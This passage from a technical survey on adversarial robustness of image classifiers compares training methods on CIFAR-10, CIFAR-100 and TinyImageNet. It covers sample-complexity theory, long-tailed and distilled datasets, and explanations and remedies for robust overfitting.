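- With the class averages, ½ · (0.21 · 2² + 0.03 · 1² + 0.0175 · 1²) = 0.44, of which the dog–cat pair contributes 95%.

(The factor is ½ because the double sum counts every pair twice.) The class averages therefore direct training towards the confusions typical of the class, even when the network is wrong about a particular image.

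IKL also lets the first part of the loss change both sets of logits. Cui and colleagues added the two changes one at a time on CIFAR-100, with a WRN-34-10 and a strong version of TRADES. Robust accuracy was 30.20% with DKL, 30.42% when both sets of logits could change, and 31.91% with the class averages as well. Most of the gain came from the class averages, which also raised clean accuracy by 3 points. This last network is listed as DKL on the RobustBench leaderboard.

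### Comparing the gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

If relations between classes matter more when there are more classes, methods that use these relations should gain more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Methods that don't use them serve as a comparison, and two from 2026 also have AutoAttack results on TinyImageNet.

RAAT, the method in *Robust Alignment*, uses weaker training attacks on images close to a decision boundary, meaning those that an attack with only a tenth of the usual budget can push across it. It does so because, in tests on CIFAR-10, changing the strength of the training attack on these images affected clean accuracy but hardly affected robustness. RAAT also makes two altered copies of each image (by cropping, for example), attacks both and blends the results. It trains the network so that its prediction for the blend matches the same blend of its predictions for the two unattacked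 copies.

A3, the add-on module from *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, sits near the end of the network and learns to scale down the network's internal signals by different amounts. During training it also produces a scaled-up version, and the loss encourages the network to do worse with that version than with the scaled-down one. Testing uses only the scaled-down version. Neither RAAT nor A3 uses information about which classes are similar.

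The table shows the change in robust accuracy in percentage points, with the change in clean accuracy in brackets. Each row compares networks with the same architecture. ACAT, the baseline in two of the IKL rows, is a version of TRADES that raises the perturbation budget during training. IKL training without generated images does the same.

| Method and baseline | Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
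|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBGAT with penalty, over TRADES | WRN-34-10 | +0.5 (−2.9) | +2.5 (+3.9) | PGD only |
| LBGAT alone, over TRADES | WRN-34-10 | +0.2 (+3.3) | +0.2 (+13.5) | PGD only |
| IKL, over ACAT | WRN-34-10 | +1.7 (+2.4) | +1.7 (0.0) | – |
| IKL, over ACAT, both with stronger augmentation | WRN-34-10 | +0.6 (−3.4) | +1.2 (−2.7) | – |
| IKL, over KL, both with generated images | WRN-28-10 | +0.4 (−0.3) | +0.4 (+1.3) | – |
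| RAAT, over PGD training | ResNet-18 | +1.2 (+0.8) | +0.6 (+2.0) | +0.8 (+0.5) |
| RAAT, over PGD training | WRN-28-10 | +0.8 (+0.1) | +0.5 (−0.1) | +1.3 (+1.5) |
| A3, over PGD training | WRN-34-10 | +3.4 (−0.9) | +4.0 (−0.2) | +1.6 (−0.9) |

LBGAT clearly helps more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, but IKL's gains are similar on both, except in the row with stronger augmentation. RAAT improves robust accuracy somewhat less on CIFAR-100. A3 helps about as much on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10. Its average gain across two architectures and three training methods is 2.4 points on CIFAR-10, 2.7 on CIFAR-100 and 1.8 on TinyImageNet. So using class relations sometimes seems to help more when there are many classes, but two methods are too few to establish a rule.

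Scores on the datasets with more classes remain low. RAAT's WRN-28-10 reaches 27.81% on CIFAR-100 and 21.30% on TinyImageNet, and A3's WRN-34-10 reaches 27.68% and 20.43%. LBGAT had already reached 29.34% on CIFAR-100 in 2020 with the same architecture as A3.

A3's gains are the largest in the table partly because its baseline is weak. That baseline, a PGD-trained WRN-34-10, scores 48.18% on CIFAR-10, while RAAT's baseline scores 50.96% with a smaller network. A3 also makes ordinary PGD a less reliable measure of robustness. On CIFAR-10, the baseline's accuracy is 3.4 points lower under AutoAttack than under 20-step PGD, but with A3 it is 6.7 points lower. An attack designed for the module might reduce its advantage further.

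Class relations may also help because the class averages make up for a shortage of examples, giving the network information about each class that it could otherwise learn from more images. Replacing the KL loss with IKL on CIFAR-100 gained 1.6 points without generated images but only 0.35 with 50 million of them, even though generated images change neither the number of classes nor their similarity. This drop would be expected if making up for the shortage were the main effect of the class averages. But part of it may come from the stronger baseline, which leaves less room for improvement, and the two experiments also used different architectures.

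## Why does robust learning need more examples per class?

On ordinary images, many of the small errors in what a classifier has learned about its classes cancel out, but an attacker can make them all add up. A robust classifier therefore has to learn each class more precisely, which takes more examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this for an artificial two-class problem in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). Experiments on photographs suggest the same, but they don't show how much of the gap between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 comes from CIFAR-100 having 500 images per class instead of 5,000.

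### A theorem for two classes

In the model of Schmidt and colleagues, an image is a list of d numbers, and the two classes have templates θ and −θ. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its image is the template yθ plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every number. The length of θ is √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1. σ can be larger than that, up to a constant times d^(1/4).

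The learner doesn't know θ and has to estimate it from n labelled examples. The theorem has three parts:

1. Without an attacker, one example x is enough. The classifier uses y·x as its weights, computes the weighted sum of a new image's entries, and answers with the sign of the sum. With high probability, its error is at most 1%.
2. If an attacker can change every entry by up to ε, then 64ε²√d examples are enough for a robust error of at most 1%. The classifier uses the average of y·x over the examples as its weights. The proof requires σ ≤ d^(1/4)/32 and an ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. For a smaller ε, one example is enough.
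3. If n ≤ ε²σ²/(8 ln d), every learning method has an expected robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/d) on a randomly drawn template. Always giving the same answer has an error of ½, so the examples are practically worthless.

When σ is proportional to d^(1/4), σ² is proportional to √d, so the third bound grows like ε²√d / ln d. The number of examples that is enough and the number that is too few therefore both grow as √d, ignoring constants and the logarithm.

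### How the attacker uses the noise

A CIFAR image has d = 3,072 colour values. If every entry of θ is +1 or −1, a direct calculation shows that one example gives an ordinary error of 1% when σ is about 4.8. The noise in each entry is then almost five times as large as the signal.

The weights learned from that one example are mostly noise too, with an average size of 3.9. This noise does limited harm on a new image because it is unrelated to the noise in that image, so the products of the two largely cancel. The signal contributes 1 per entry on average, or 3,072 in total, while the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of about 1,320, so the sum has the wrong sign about 1% of the time.

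As with the panda image, an attacker can make many small changes add up by moving each entry by ε against the sign of its weight. This works even where the weight is pure noise. With ε = 0.25, the attacker removes 0.25 × 3.9 ≈ 0.98 per entry, which is almost the whole signal. Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n and leaves the attacker less to work with:

| Examples | Average size of a weight | Ordinary error | Robust error, ε = 0.25 |
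|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 1% | 49% |
| 2 | 2.8 | 0.06% | 17% |
| 3 | 2.4 | below 0.01% | 6% |
| 5 | 1.9 | below 0.01% | 0.6% |

(The figures are approximate, because the result depends somewhat on which examples the learner happens to get.)

The √d in the theorem comes from the same calculation. The classifier fails when ε times the average weight reaches 1, so the noise in the weights, σ/√n, has to stay below roughly 1/ε. So n has to be at least about ε²σ², and σ² can grow as √d under the theorem.

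That explains why averaging needs many examples, but a cleverer method might need fewer. The third part of the theorem rules this out with an argument about what the examples can reveal. After seeing n examples, the learner's best estimate of the template is

μ = n/(σ² + n) · (average of y·x)

As far as the learner can tell, new images of class +1 are scattered around μ and new images of class −1 around −μ, with the same spread. If no entry of μ is larger than ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract μ from every image of class +1 and add it to every image of class −1. Both classes are then scattered identically around zero, and no classifier can do better than guessing. With few examples, the factor n/(σ² + n) is small, which keeps the entries of μ within ε. The logarithm appears because even the largest of the d random entries must be within ε, and that maximum grows slowly with d.

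### Why 55 is not a prediction for photographs

The theorem describes how the number of examples required grows in very high dimensions, and its constants are too loose for a 32×32 image. The square root of 3,072 is about 55, but that isn't the number of examples required in the model, let alone the number of images required for a CIFAR class. At ε = 0.25, the second part of the theorem guarantees success with 222 examples, but only for σ up to 0.23, where a direct calculation shows that one is enough. At the much higher noise of the worked example, the third part rules out success only with 0.02 examples or fewer, which is no restriction, while the calculation in the table gives about five.

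In the theorem, the required number of examples grows with d because the noise level σ also rises with d, which keeps the ordinary problem just easy enough to learn from one example. If σ were fixed, adding more entries to the image would not increase the number. Real images may not follow this pattern. A TinyImageNet picture has four times as many colour values as a CIFAR picture, so √d doubles to about 111, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar and do not carry independent noise.

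Schmidt and colleagues give two reasons the bound might not hold for real images. The noise may be much smaller than the model allows. A learner may also start with useful assumptions about what images look like, whereas the bound averages over random, unstructured templates. Convolutional networks have some of these assumptions built in, because they apply the same filters everywhere in an image.

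### When a nonlinear classifier closes the gap

Some data need no extra examples for robustness. In a second model from Schmidt and colleagues, each entry of an image is +1 or −1 and matches the class template with probability ½ + τ. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy if τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4). For d = 3,072 and an error of 1%, one example is enough if each entry matches the template about two thirds of the time.

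A linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the entries, still needs many more examples to be robust. Its robust error stays above ½ − γ as long as n is below a constant times ε²γ²d / ln(d/γ). No linear classifier can resist perturbations much larger than τ, however many examples it has. At that limit, ε² is proportional to 1/√d, so the bound again grows roughly as √d rather than in proportion to d.

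Adding one nonlinear step before classification removes the difference. The step replaces every entry that is zero or above with +1 and every negative entry with −1. An attacker with ε < 1 cannot change the sign of any entry, so this restores the original image exactly. The classifier learned from a single example then has a robust error of at most 1%.

MNIST digits are nearly black and white, so thresholding the pixels should also work there. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of their MNIST network with fixed thresholds, and the network needed significantly fewer images to become robust. On CIFAR-10 the thresholds made no significant difference, as expected, because photographs are full of intermediate colours. The number of examples needed for robustness thus depends on the kind of image, even when the problems are equally easy without an attacker.

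### From two classes to a hundred

The theorem is about the total number of examples. Its two classes are mirror images, so every example is equally informative about both. If 100 classes had unrelated templates, an image of a maple would provide no information about bicycles. Each class would need its own examples, so the relevant number for CIFAR-100 would be its 500 images per class.

Real classes share edges, textures and parts, so pictures of maples and oaks can teach a network which features of a willow survive an attack. If all classes used the same features, the relevant number of examples would be closer to the size of the whole training set, which is 50,000 images for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The theorem doesn't show where CIFAR-100 lies between this extreme and the one where classes share no features.

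The result also provides little information about training. The lower bound applies to every learning method, including deep networks, but only on Gaussian data. The upper bound applies to a simple averaging method. A deep network trained with PGD may need many more examples than the data strictly require.

### Fewer images, the same ten classes

Schmidt and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which all have ten classes. They used PGD at several budgets to train networks on random subsets of different sizes, with equal numbers from each class. For each subset size and test budget, they kept the best score across all combinations of training budget and network size.

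On all three datasets, reaching a given robust accuracy required significantly more images than reaching the same ordinary accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a network's robust accuracy can never exceed its ordinary accuracy and so has to reach any given level later, if at all. The SVHN result is more informative. With more than 600,000 images available, ordinary accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did.

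CIFAR-10 is too small to show such a plateau, but a wide network trained on the full dataset still showed the shortage of examples. It learned to classify the attacked training images almost perfectly, yet it classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly, compared with about 87% of unmodified ones. On MNIST, robust test accuracy was around 90%, close to the training figure. So even CIFAR-10's 5,000 training photographs per class were too few for robustness to carry over to new images, and CIFAR-100 has only 500 per class.

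The number of images is also a crude measure, because some help training more than others. Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, reduced the large pool of unlabelled or generated images that some methods add to the labelled training set. They kept mainly the extra images close to the network's decision boundary, with some others for balance. Robust accuracy stayed nearly the same with a fifth to a tenth of the extra images. On SVHN, for example, a well-chosen 10% of the generated images did about as well as the whole pool. They kept all the labelled images, so this doesn't show how few labelled examples per class would be enough.

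### Rare and common classes in one network

Unbalanced datasets let researchers compare classes with many and few examples within a single network. Researchers make CIFAR-10-LT and CIFAR-100-LT (LT for "long-tailed") by removing more and more images from successive classes. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest. CIFAR-10-LT usually has a ratio of 50, so if the largest class keeps all 5,000 images, the smallest has 100. CIFAR-100-LT usually has a ratio of 10, so the corresponding numbers are 500 and 50.

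Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, measured the rarest classes separately, using ResNet-18s and a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. The smallest class in CIFAR-10-LT is the last one, which is truck in the dataset's usual order. After ordinary PGD training on the unbalanced data, accuracy on this class was 12.7% on clean images and 1.0% under attack. In the balanced experiments of Tian and colleagues, truck was the second most robust class, at 66.8%. The number of classes and their similarity are the same in both cases.

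Much of this collapse comes from imbalance rather than from too little information about trucks. If most training images show something else, a network lowers its average loss by rarely answering "truck". A common correction, the balanced softmax, adds τ·ln(nᵢ) to the logit of each class i during training, where nᵢ is the number of images in the class. With τ = 1, a class with 5,000 images has ln(50) ≈ 3.9 more added to its logit than a class with 100. To classify trucks correctly despite this difference, the network has to learn higher truck logits, which remain when the added terms are removed at test time.

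Networks trained with this correction on the same unbalanced data scored 22.0% to 33.1% on the rarest class under attack, depending on the rest of the method. Cho and colleagues reached 36.9% by adding a teacher, a network of the same architecture that they first trained on a balanced selection of the images. So better training recovers more than half of the drop from about 67% to 1%. The remaining 30 points or so are a plausible estimate of the accuracy lost to the missing truck images, but a rough one, because the networks and training details differ between the two studies.

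The theory in Cho and colleagues' paper also separates imbalance from shortage. They use two Gaussian classes again, with d independent entries centred on η or −η and a noise level of 1, but one class is r times as common as the other. For the classifier with the lowest possible robust error overall, the robust error on the rare class is

Φ( −√d·(η − ε) + ln r / (2√d·(η − ε)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the classifier with the lowest ordinary error, the last denominator contains η instead of η − ε, so the second term is smaller. With d = 2, η = 1, ε = 0.5 and r = 5, the robust error on the rare class is 45% for the ordinary classifier and 67% for the robust one. The attack brings the two classes closer together, and when they overlap more, favouring the common class reduces the overall error. Both classifiers are calculated from the exact distribution, so a shortage of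 examples does not cause this result.

A similar reversal occurred on CIFAR-10-LT. At a small perturbation budget of 2/255, the rare class was more robust after ordinary training than after adversarial training, although adversarial training did better overall.

### What happens as the rare classes shrink

Changing the imbalance ratio gives something close to a learning curve for the ten rarest classes of CIFAR-100-LT. These are the results after the last training epoch for AT-BSL, which is PGD training with the balanced softmax, and for the teacher method of Cho and colleagues:

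| Images in the smallest class | AT-BSL, clean | AT-BSL, under PGD | With teacher, clean | With teacher, under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40.0% | 13.7% | 43.8% | 20.4% |
| 50 | 31.5% | 9.1% | 37.9% | 17.6% |
| 25 | 27.1% | 7.9% | 32.5% | 13.7% |
| 10 | 17.8% | 4.4% | 19.2% | 5.8% |

With the teacher, going from 100 images to 10 reduces clean accuracy by a factor of 2.3 and accuracy under attack by a factor of 3.5. The share of correctly classified images that remain correctly classified under attack falls from 47% to 30% with the teacher, and from 34% to 25% with AT-BSL. Scarcity therefore harms robustness more than clean accuracy, as one would expect from the theorem.

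The evidence for the pattern is modest. A third method also shows it, but a fourth, RoBal, shows the opposite. When each network is tested at its best epoch instead of its last, only the teacher method still shows a steady fall. The other classes also shrink as the ratio rises, so the network has fewer images to learn shared features from. In every version, much of the loss under attack comes from failing to recognise the unmodified images.

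Another experiment by Cho and colleagues suggests that shared features may matter a great deal. They trained their teacher on CIFAR-100-LT with the same number of images per class, repeating images from the rare classes and discarding some from the common ones. With a ratio of 10, their settings give 250 images per class, so each photograph in a class of 50 appears five times. The teacher's accuracy under attack was 14.1% on the rarest classes and 14.9% overall. Classes with about 50 different photographs therefore did almost as well as the average class, which had many more. However, the rarest classes may be easier than average, and checking this would require a network trained on the full CIFAR-100.

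Changing the attack used in training can help rare classes even without new images. In *Taming the Long Tail*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) train with a larger perturbation budget for rare classes and a smaller one for common classes, which pushes the decision boundary away from the rare ones. A class's budget rises with √(ln K), where K is the size of the largest class divided by the size of that class. At a moderate setting on CIFAR-100-LT, the largest class gets 5.6/255 and the smallest about 10/255, if class sizes fall off exponentially. The method also raises all budgets gradually from zero at the start of training.

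They added this to several existing methods with a WRN-28-10 and measured accuracy under PGD on the rarest 80% of the CIFAR-100-LT classes. Accuracy rose by 3.0 to 4.9 points with five of the methods, and the best result rose from 18.8% to 23.3%. An unbalanced dataset therefore exaggerates how much a shortage of images alone would hurt.

A class can also be less robust than others even when it has more training examples. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) reports that cat (class 3) remains the least robust class in CIFAR-10-LT, as it is in the balanced dataset, although it has far more images than the classes after it.

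Long-tailed results for 1,000 classes are lower still. In *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution* (2021), a ResNet-50 trained on an unbalanced ImageNet scored 9.5% under PGD at 4/255, and 11.9% with a method designed for rare classes. The networks were trained with a one-step attack, which takes little compute, so the training may be as responsible for the low scores as the data.

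### One to fifty distilled images per class

Dataset distillation goes to a further extreme by compressing a training set into a handful of artificial images per class. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Margin and Boundary*, designed such images to make the resulting network robust. Their method, C²R, concentrates on the images that an attack can most easily push across a decision boundary, and it pulls the features of different classes apart. These are its results with small convolutional networks:

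| Dataset | Images per class | Clean | AutoAttack, 2/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 35.0% | 21.2% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 48.3% | 19.0% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 64.7% | 22.5% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 14.3% | 6.8% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 37.1% | 7.0% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 48.3% | 6.5% | 0.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | 5.4% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| TinyImageNet | 10 | 18.0% | 1.2% | less than 0.1% |
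| TinyImageNet | 50 | 27.5% | 1.1% | 0.1% |

Going from 1 to 50 images per class more than triples clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, but accuracy under AutoAttack hardly changes, even at a quarter of the usual perturbation budget. With a budget of 8/255, every CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack is below the 10% that a network would get by always predicting the same class.

This resembles the gap in the theorem, but distilled images are made by adjusting pixels rather than by taking a small sample of real images. At each step, C²R attacks a batch from the full real training set and uses the results to decide which classes and cases to work on. It then changes the pixels of the distilled images to reduce its loss. Fifty distilled images can therefore carry information from all 5,000 photographs of a CIFAR-10 class, and fifty ordinary photographs would probably give lower clean accuracy.

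For robustness, distilled images may well be less useful than the same number of real photographs. In the standard formulation that Li and colleagues use, the final network trains on the distilled images with the ordinary loss, so any robustness has to come from the images. With 50 distilled images per class, the network classified only 0.7% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly under PGD at 8/255. The rarest classes of CIFAR-100-LT have about 50 real photographs each, and Cho and colleagues' network classified 17.9% of their test images correctly under the same attack. However, Cho and colleagues' network was also larger, used adversarial training, and could learn from thousands of photographs of other classes.

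## Why does robustness decline late in training on small datasets?

A shortage of images probably also explains why adversarially trained networks get worse when training goes on too long. They seem to start memorizing attacked training images, and what they memorize makes them easier to fool on new images. On CIFAR-100, a small network loses about 5 points of robust accuracy this way by the end of a common training schedule. Several remedies prevent the loss, but they improve on the network's best score by only one to three points.

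### The fall after the first cut in the learning rate

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 using a common schedule of 200 epochs, with the learning rate divided by ten after epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, although robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. They called this robust overfitting. Clean test accuracy rose slightly over the same epochs, from 86.1% to 86.6%, so someone watching only clean accuracy would miss the problem.

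Cutting the learning rate doesn't seem to cause the decline. When Rice and colleagues lowered the rate gradually, robust accuracy still declined, though more smoothly and from a lower peak. On SVHN, the decline began before the first cut. Larger networks reached higher peaks but also declined.

Rice and colleagues used a larger network for CIFAR-10 than for CIFAR-100. Li, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Subspace Adversarial Training*, used the same small network, a PreActResNet-18, on three datasets. The best checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) is the one that did best on held-out training images, and the final score is an average over the last five epochs:

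| Dataset | Attack | Best | Final | Drop in points | Drop as a share of the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 20 steps | 51.09% | 42.92% | 8.2 | 16% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD, 20 steps | 26.80% | 19.38% | 7.4 | 28% |
| TinyImageNet | PGD, 20 steps | 19.84% | 14.18% | 5.7 | 29% |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 47.29% | 41.08% | 6.2 | 13% |
| CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack | 22.83% | 18.12% | 4.7 | 21% |

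(The TinyImageNet network trained for 100 epochs instead of 200, but each epoch has twice as many images.)

The datasets with fewer images per class lose slightly fewer points of robust accuracy but a larger share of it. The share seems the fairer measure, because a network can only lose robust accuracy on images it had classified robustly. With an ℓ2 budget of 128/255, CIFAR-100 does worse than CIFAR-10 on both measures. Its accuracy under PGD fell by 5.2 points, against 2.5 on CIFAR-10, and Rice and colleagues found nearly the same drops.

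The evidence on TinyImageNet is less consistent. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, also trained a PreActResNet-18 on all three datasets and tested it with AutoAttack. Their CIFAR results are close to those in the table, but on TinyImageNet robust accuracy fell only from a best of 17.20% to 15.40%, a relative drop of about a tenth.

### Does the decline depend on the number of examples per class?

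The best evidence with a fixed number of classes comes from adding images. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with and without 500,000 extra photographs labelled by another network. Robustness clearly declined late in training without the extra photographs, but not with them. Generated images also prevent the decline. Rice and colleagues likewise saw no severe decline with such extra photographs, although robust accuracy then varied a lot from one epoch to the next.

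Going from 5,000 images per class to many more therefore removes the decline. Nobody seems to have measured the opposite case, by comparing the best and final checkpoints of networks trained on, say, 5,000, 2,000 and 500 images from each CIFAR-10 class. Two experiments come close:

- *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (2020) reports results for ResNet-18s trained on differently sized subsets of the CIFAR datasets. The gap between training and test loss shrank as the subsets grew. But a large gap doesn't imply a decline, because training accuracy can pull ahead while test accuracy stays level.
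- *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023) reports that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 55.8% to 54.6% under ten-step PGD when the number of images withheld from training rose from 1,000 to 8,000. This shows that fewer images lower the score, but not whether they steepen the later fall.

Robustness can also decline late in training on large datasets. Rice and colleagues saw robust accuracy drop from 37.3% to 14.5% on ImageNet, which has more images per class than CIFAR-100. But we can infer little from this about the effect of examples per class, because they had continued training an already finished network, and its error rate varied by about 9 points over the last few epochs.

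### Memorizing the hard images

Neural networks can memorize attacked images even when their labels are random. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, gave all the CIFAR-10 training images random labels and trained a WRN-28-10 on them with TRADES. The network reached almost 100% robust accuracy on the training set. With PGD training, it failed to learn the random labels, apparently because the gradients were too unstable.

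One explanation for the decline involves images that lie close to a decision boundary. Under attack, such an image may look partly like another class, but the network is still trained to assign full confidence to the original label. The network learns the easier images early on. Later, it can reduce its loss further only by memorizing the hard ones, which bends the decision boundary in ways that don't generalize to new images.

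To check whether some images are inherently hard, Dong, Xu and colleagues trained two networks from different random starting points and ranked all training images by each network's loss under attack. Kendall's rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.85, so the networks agreed on which image was harder in about 92% of pairs. This supports the first step of the explanation but doesn't show that memorizing the hard images causes the decline.

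Another of their results, from a method called co-teaching, comes closer to showing this. Two networks train together, and each leaves out images that are unusually hard for the other. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the late drop in accuracy under AutoAttack from 5.9 points to 1.1. It also raised the best accuracy from 47.7% to 49.6%, so leaving out the hard images helped overall.

### Labels that no longer fit the attacked image

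Dong, Liu and Shang attribute the decline to label noise, meaning training labels that are wrong or too confident. Adversarial training gives each attacked photograph the same label as the original. If attacks made a group of dog photographs so ambiguous that the right label would be 90% dog and 10% other classes, labelling them all "dog" would be comparable to mislabelling about one in ten. Similarly, the original label no longer fits an estimated 7% to 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 test images, though that estimate comes from attacks on a different network.

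They tested this by separating the altered images from the rest of adversarial training. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using a robust network, and then trained a new network on those fixed altered images in the ordinary way. With a budget of 16/255, test error fell and then rose, as in robust overfitting. It did not rise when they trained on the unmodified images, or on images with random noise as large as 80/255. The effect therefore doesn't require a constantly changing attack, and random distortion alone did not produce it. However, the budget was twice the usual one and would have changed the meaning of more images.

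If label noise causes the decline, we should also expect robustness to recover in very long runs. Ordinary networks trained on wrong labels often get worse and then improve again, a pattern called double descent. When Dong, Liu and Shang trained a WRN-28-5 adversarially with a fixed learning rate, its robust test error began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. Rice and colleagues, who trained for much less time, had concluded that double descent and robust overfitting were separate phenomena.

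The explanation must also account for why clean accuracy hardly falls. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) describes a simplified two-class version of MNIST in which some training labels were wrong. As the share of wrong labels grew, error under attack jumped, while ordinary test error rose much more slowly. This is probably because a memorized image distorts the decision boundary only in a small region. Few new images fall inside that region by chance, but an attacker can push many images into it.

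If similar classes make attacked images more ambiguous, CIFAR-100 should have more label noise than CIFAR-10. That fits CIFAR-100's larger relative decline in robustness, but nobody has measured the noise on both datasets in the same way.

### Sharp minima in weight space

Another explanation is that training ends at weights where the loss is sharp, meaning that small changes to the weights raise it quickly. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, moved a network's weights by small amounts in random directions, attacked the training images again and recorded how quickly the loss rose. The loss was flat around the network's weights up to the best epoch, then became steadily sharper as the gap between training and test accuracy grew. They found the same on CIFAR-100. Training methods that reached flatter regions also had smaller gaps.

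Flatness plausibly matters because the loss surface for new images is shifted slightly from the one for training images. In a sharp region, even a small shift can raise the loss a lot. But sharpness may result from memorization rather than being a separate cause of the decline, since fitting individual hard images takes precisely tuned weights.

Li, Wu and colleagues provide some support for that link. They found that the average gradient for a single image grew abruptly when the decline began, as if the network were fitting one image after another. They then took the weights from the first 100 epochs, found the 120 directions that best described how those weights had changed, and trained a new network that could move only in those directions. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy under AutoAttack fell only from 23.89% at its best to 23.83% at the end of training. The network had millions of weights,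 but it probably couldn't memorize many individual images by moving in only 120 directions.

### Newer tests of the explanations

In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) propose that robustness declines because networks stop using features shared by several classes. Wheels, for example, help distinguish cars and trucks from the eight other CIFAR-10 classes, but they also raise the score for "truck" when the picture shows a car. Once the training loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying less on wheels and more on features that only cars have, such as the shape of the roof. An attacker then needs to disturb fewer features to change the prediction.

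To measure this, they calculated how much each feature in the network's last layer contributed to the score of the correct class on attacked test images. They averaged these contributions within each class and compared the averages across classes. On CIFAR-10, the overlap grew until epoch 108, when robust accuracy peaked, and had dropped clearly by epoch 200. When the network learned from a teacher's soft labels, neither the overlap nor robust accuracy fell much.

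This could matter more on CIFAR-100, where every class has four closely related classes. But the evidence is correlational, and memorization could reduce the overlap as a side effect.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) follows individual test images from the best checkpoint to the last. Images that lost their robustness were still classified correctly without an attack, but they had moved closer to the decision boundary. The paper interprets this as the network keeping the useful features and adding memorized noise, which an attacker can exploit. Wei and his co-authors would instead say that the network loses some useful features. This would also move images closer to the boundary, though the remaining features may still be enough to classify clean images correctly. Removing the shared features from a network at its best checkpoint, without further training, would help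 to distinguish the two explanations.

These explanations are largely compatible. Attacked images with unsuitable labels are hard to fit, so the model has to memorize them, and memorization may produce sharp minima and crowd out shared features. The strongest evidence comes from experiments that changed the training images or labels, so the labels are probably a large part of the cause.

### How the remedies work

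Early stopping keeps the checkpoint that does best under attack on a small set of images withheld from training. Rice and colleagues withheld 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and got 53.1% robust accuracy with a PreActResNet-18, against 53.3% when they chose the checkpoint using the test set itself. On CIFAR-100, the best checkpoint from Li, Wu and colleagues scores 4.7 points higher under AutoAttack than their final one. Early stopping made plain PGD training about as robust as TRADES, whose published score had also come from an early checkpoint. However, early stopping can't raise peak robustness, and withholding 1,000 images leaves ten fewer training images in each CIFAR-100 class.

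Weight averaging keeps a second set of weights, θ′, and updates it after every training step:

θ′ ← τ · θ′ + (1 − τ) · θ

Training continues with the current weights θ, but testing uses the averaged weights θ′. Rebuffi and colleagues set τ to 0.999, so the average mainly covers the last 1,000 steps, or about ten epochs with their batch size. It acts like a vote among recent versions of the network, which make different mistakes. Once those versions have all begun to overfit, the average gets worse too.

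On CIFAR-10, averaging raised a WRN-28-10 from 53.7% to 54.4%. The only comparison for CIFAR-100 is indirect. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) lists 26.9% under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 with PGD training and averaging, two to four points above the best unaveraged networks of similar size in this section. Some of that difference may come from other training details. In *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025), a related method that blends weights during training reached 26.1% on CIFAR-100, 2 points above the best of four baselines, and its robustness declined little at the end of training.

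Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) looks for flat regions directly. For each batch, it takes these steps:

1. PGD attacks the images.
2. A gradient step finds a small change v to the weights that raises the loss on the whole batch. In each layer, v may be at most a fixed fraction of the size of the weights.
3. The program computes the training gradient at the changed weights, w + v.
4. It removes v and applies the update to the original weights w.

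Suppose two settings of a weight give the same loss, but changing the weight by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 at one setting and by 0.005 at the other. Ordinary training does not favour either setting, whereas AWP favours the second. On CIFAR-100, the AWP network on RobustBench scores 28.86%, 2 points above a TRADES network of the same architecture that Cui and colleagues tested. The two results come from separate studies, so the difference is only a rough estimate of the gain from AWP.

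Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct class slightly below 1 and divides the rest equally among the other classes, which makes the network less likely to become fully confident about an ambiguous image. Dong, Xu and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, where it raised the best AutoAttack score from 47.7% to 49.0%, but the score still fell by 4.6 points late in training. Labels that differ from image to image work better. Their own method, temporal ensembling, keeps a running average of the network's predictions for each training image and penalizes predictions that differ from it.

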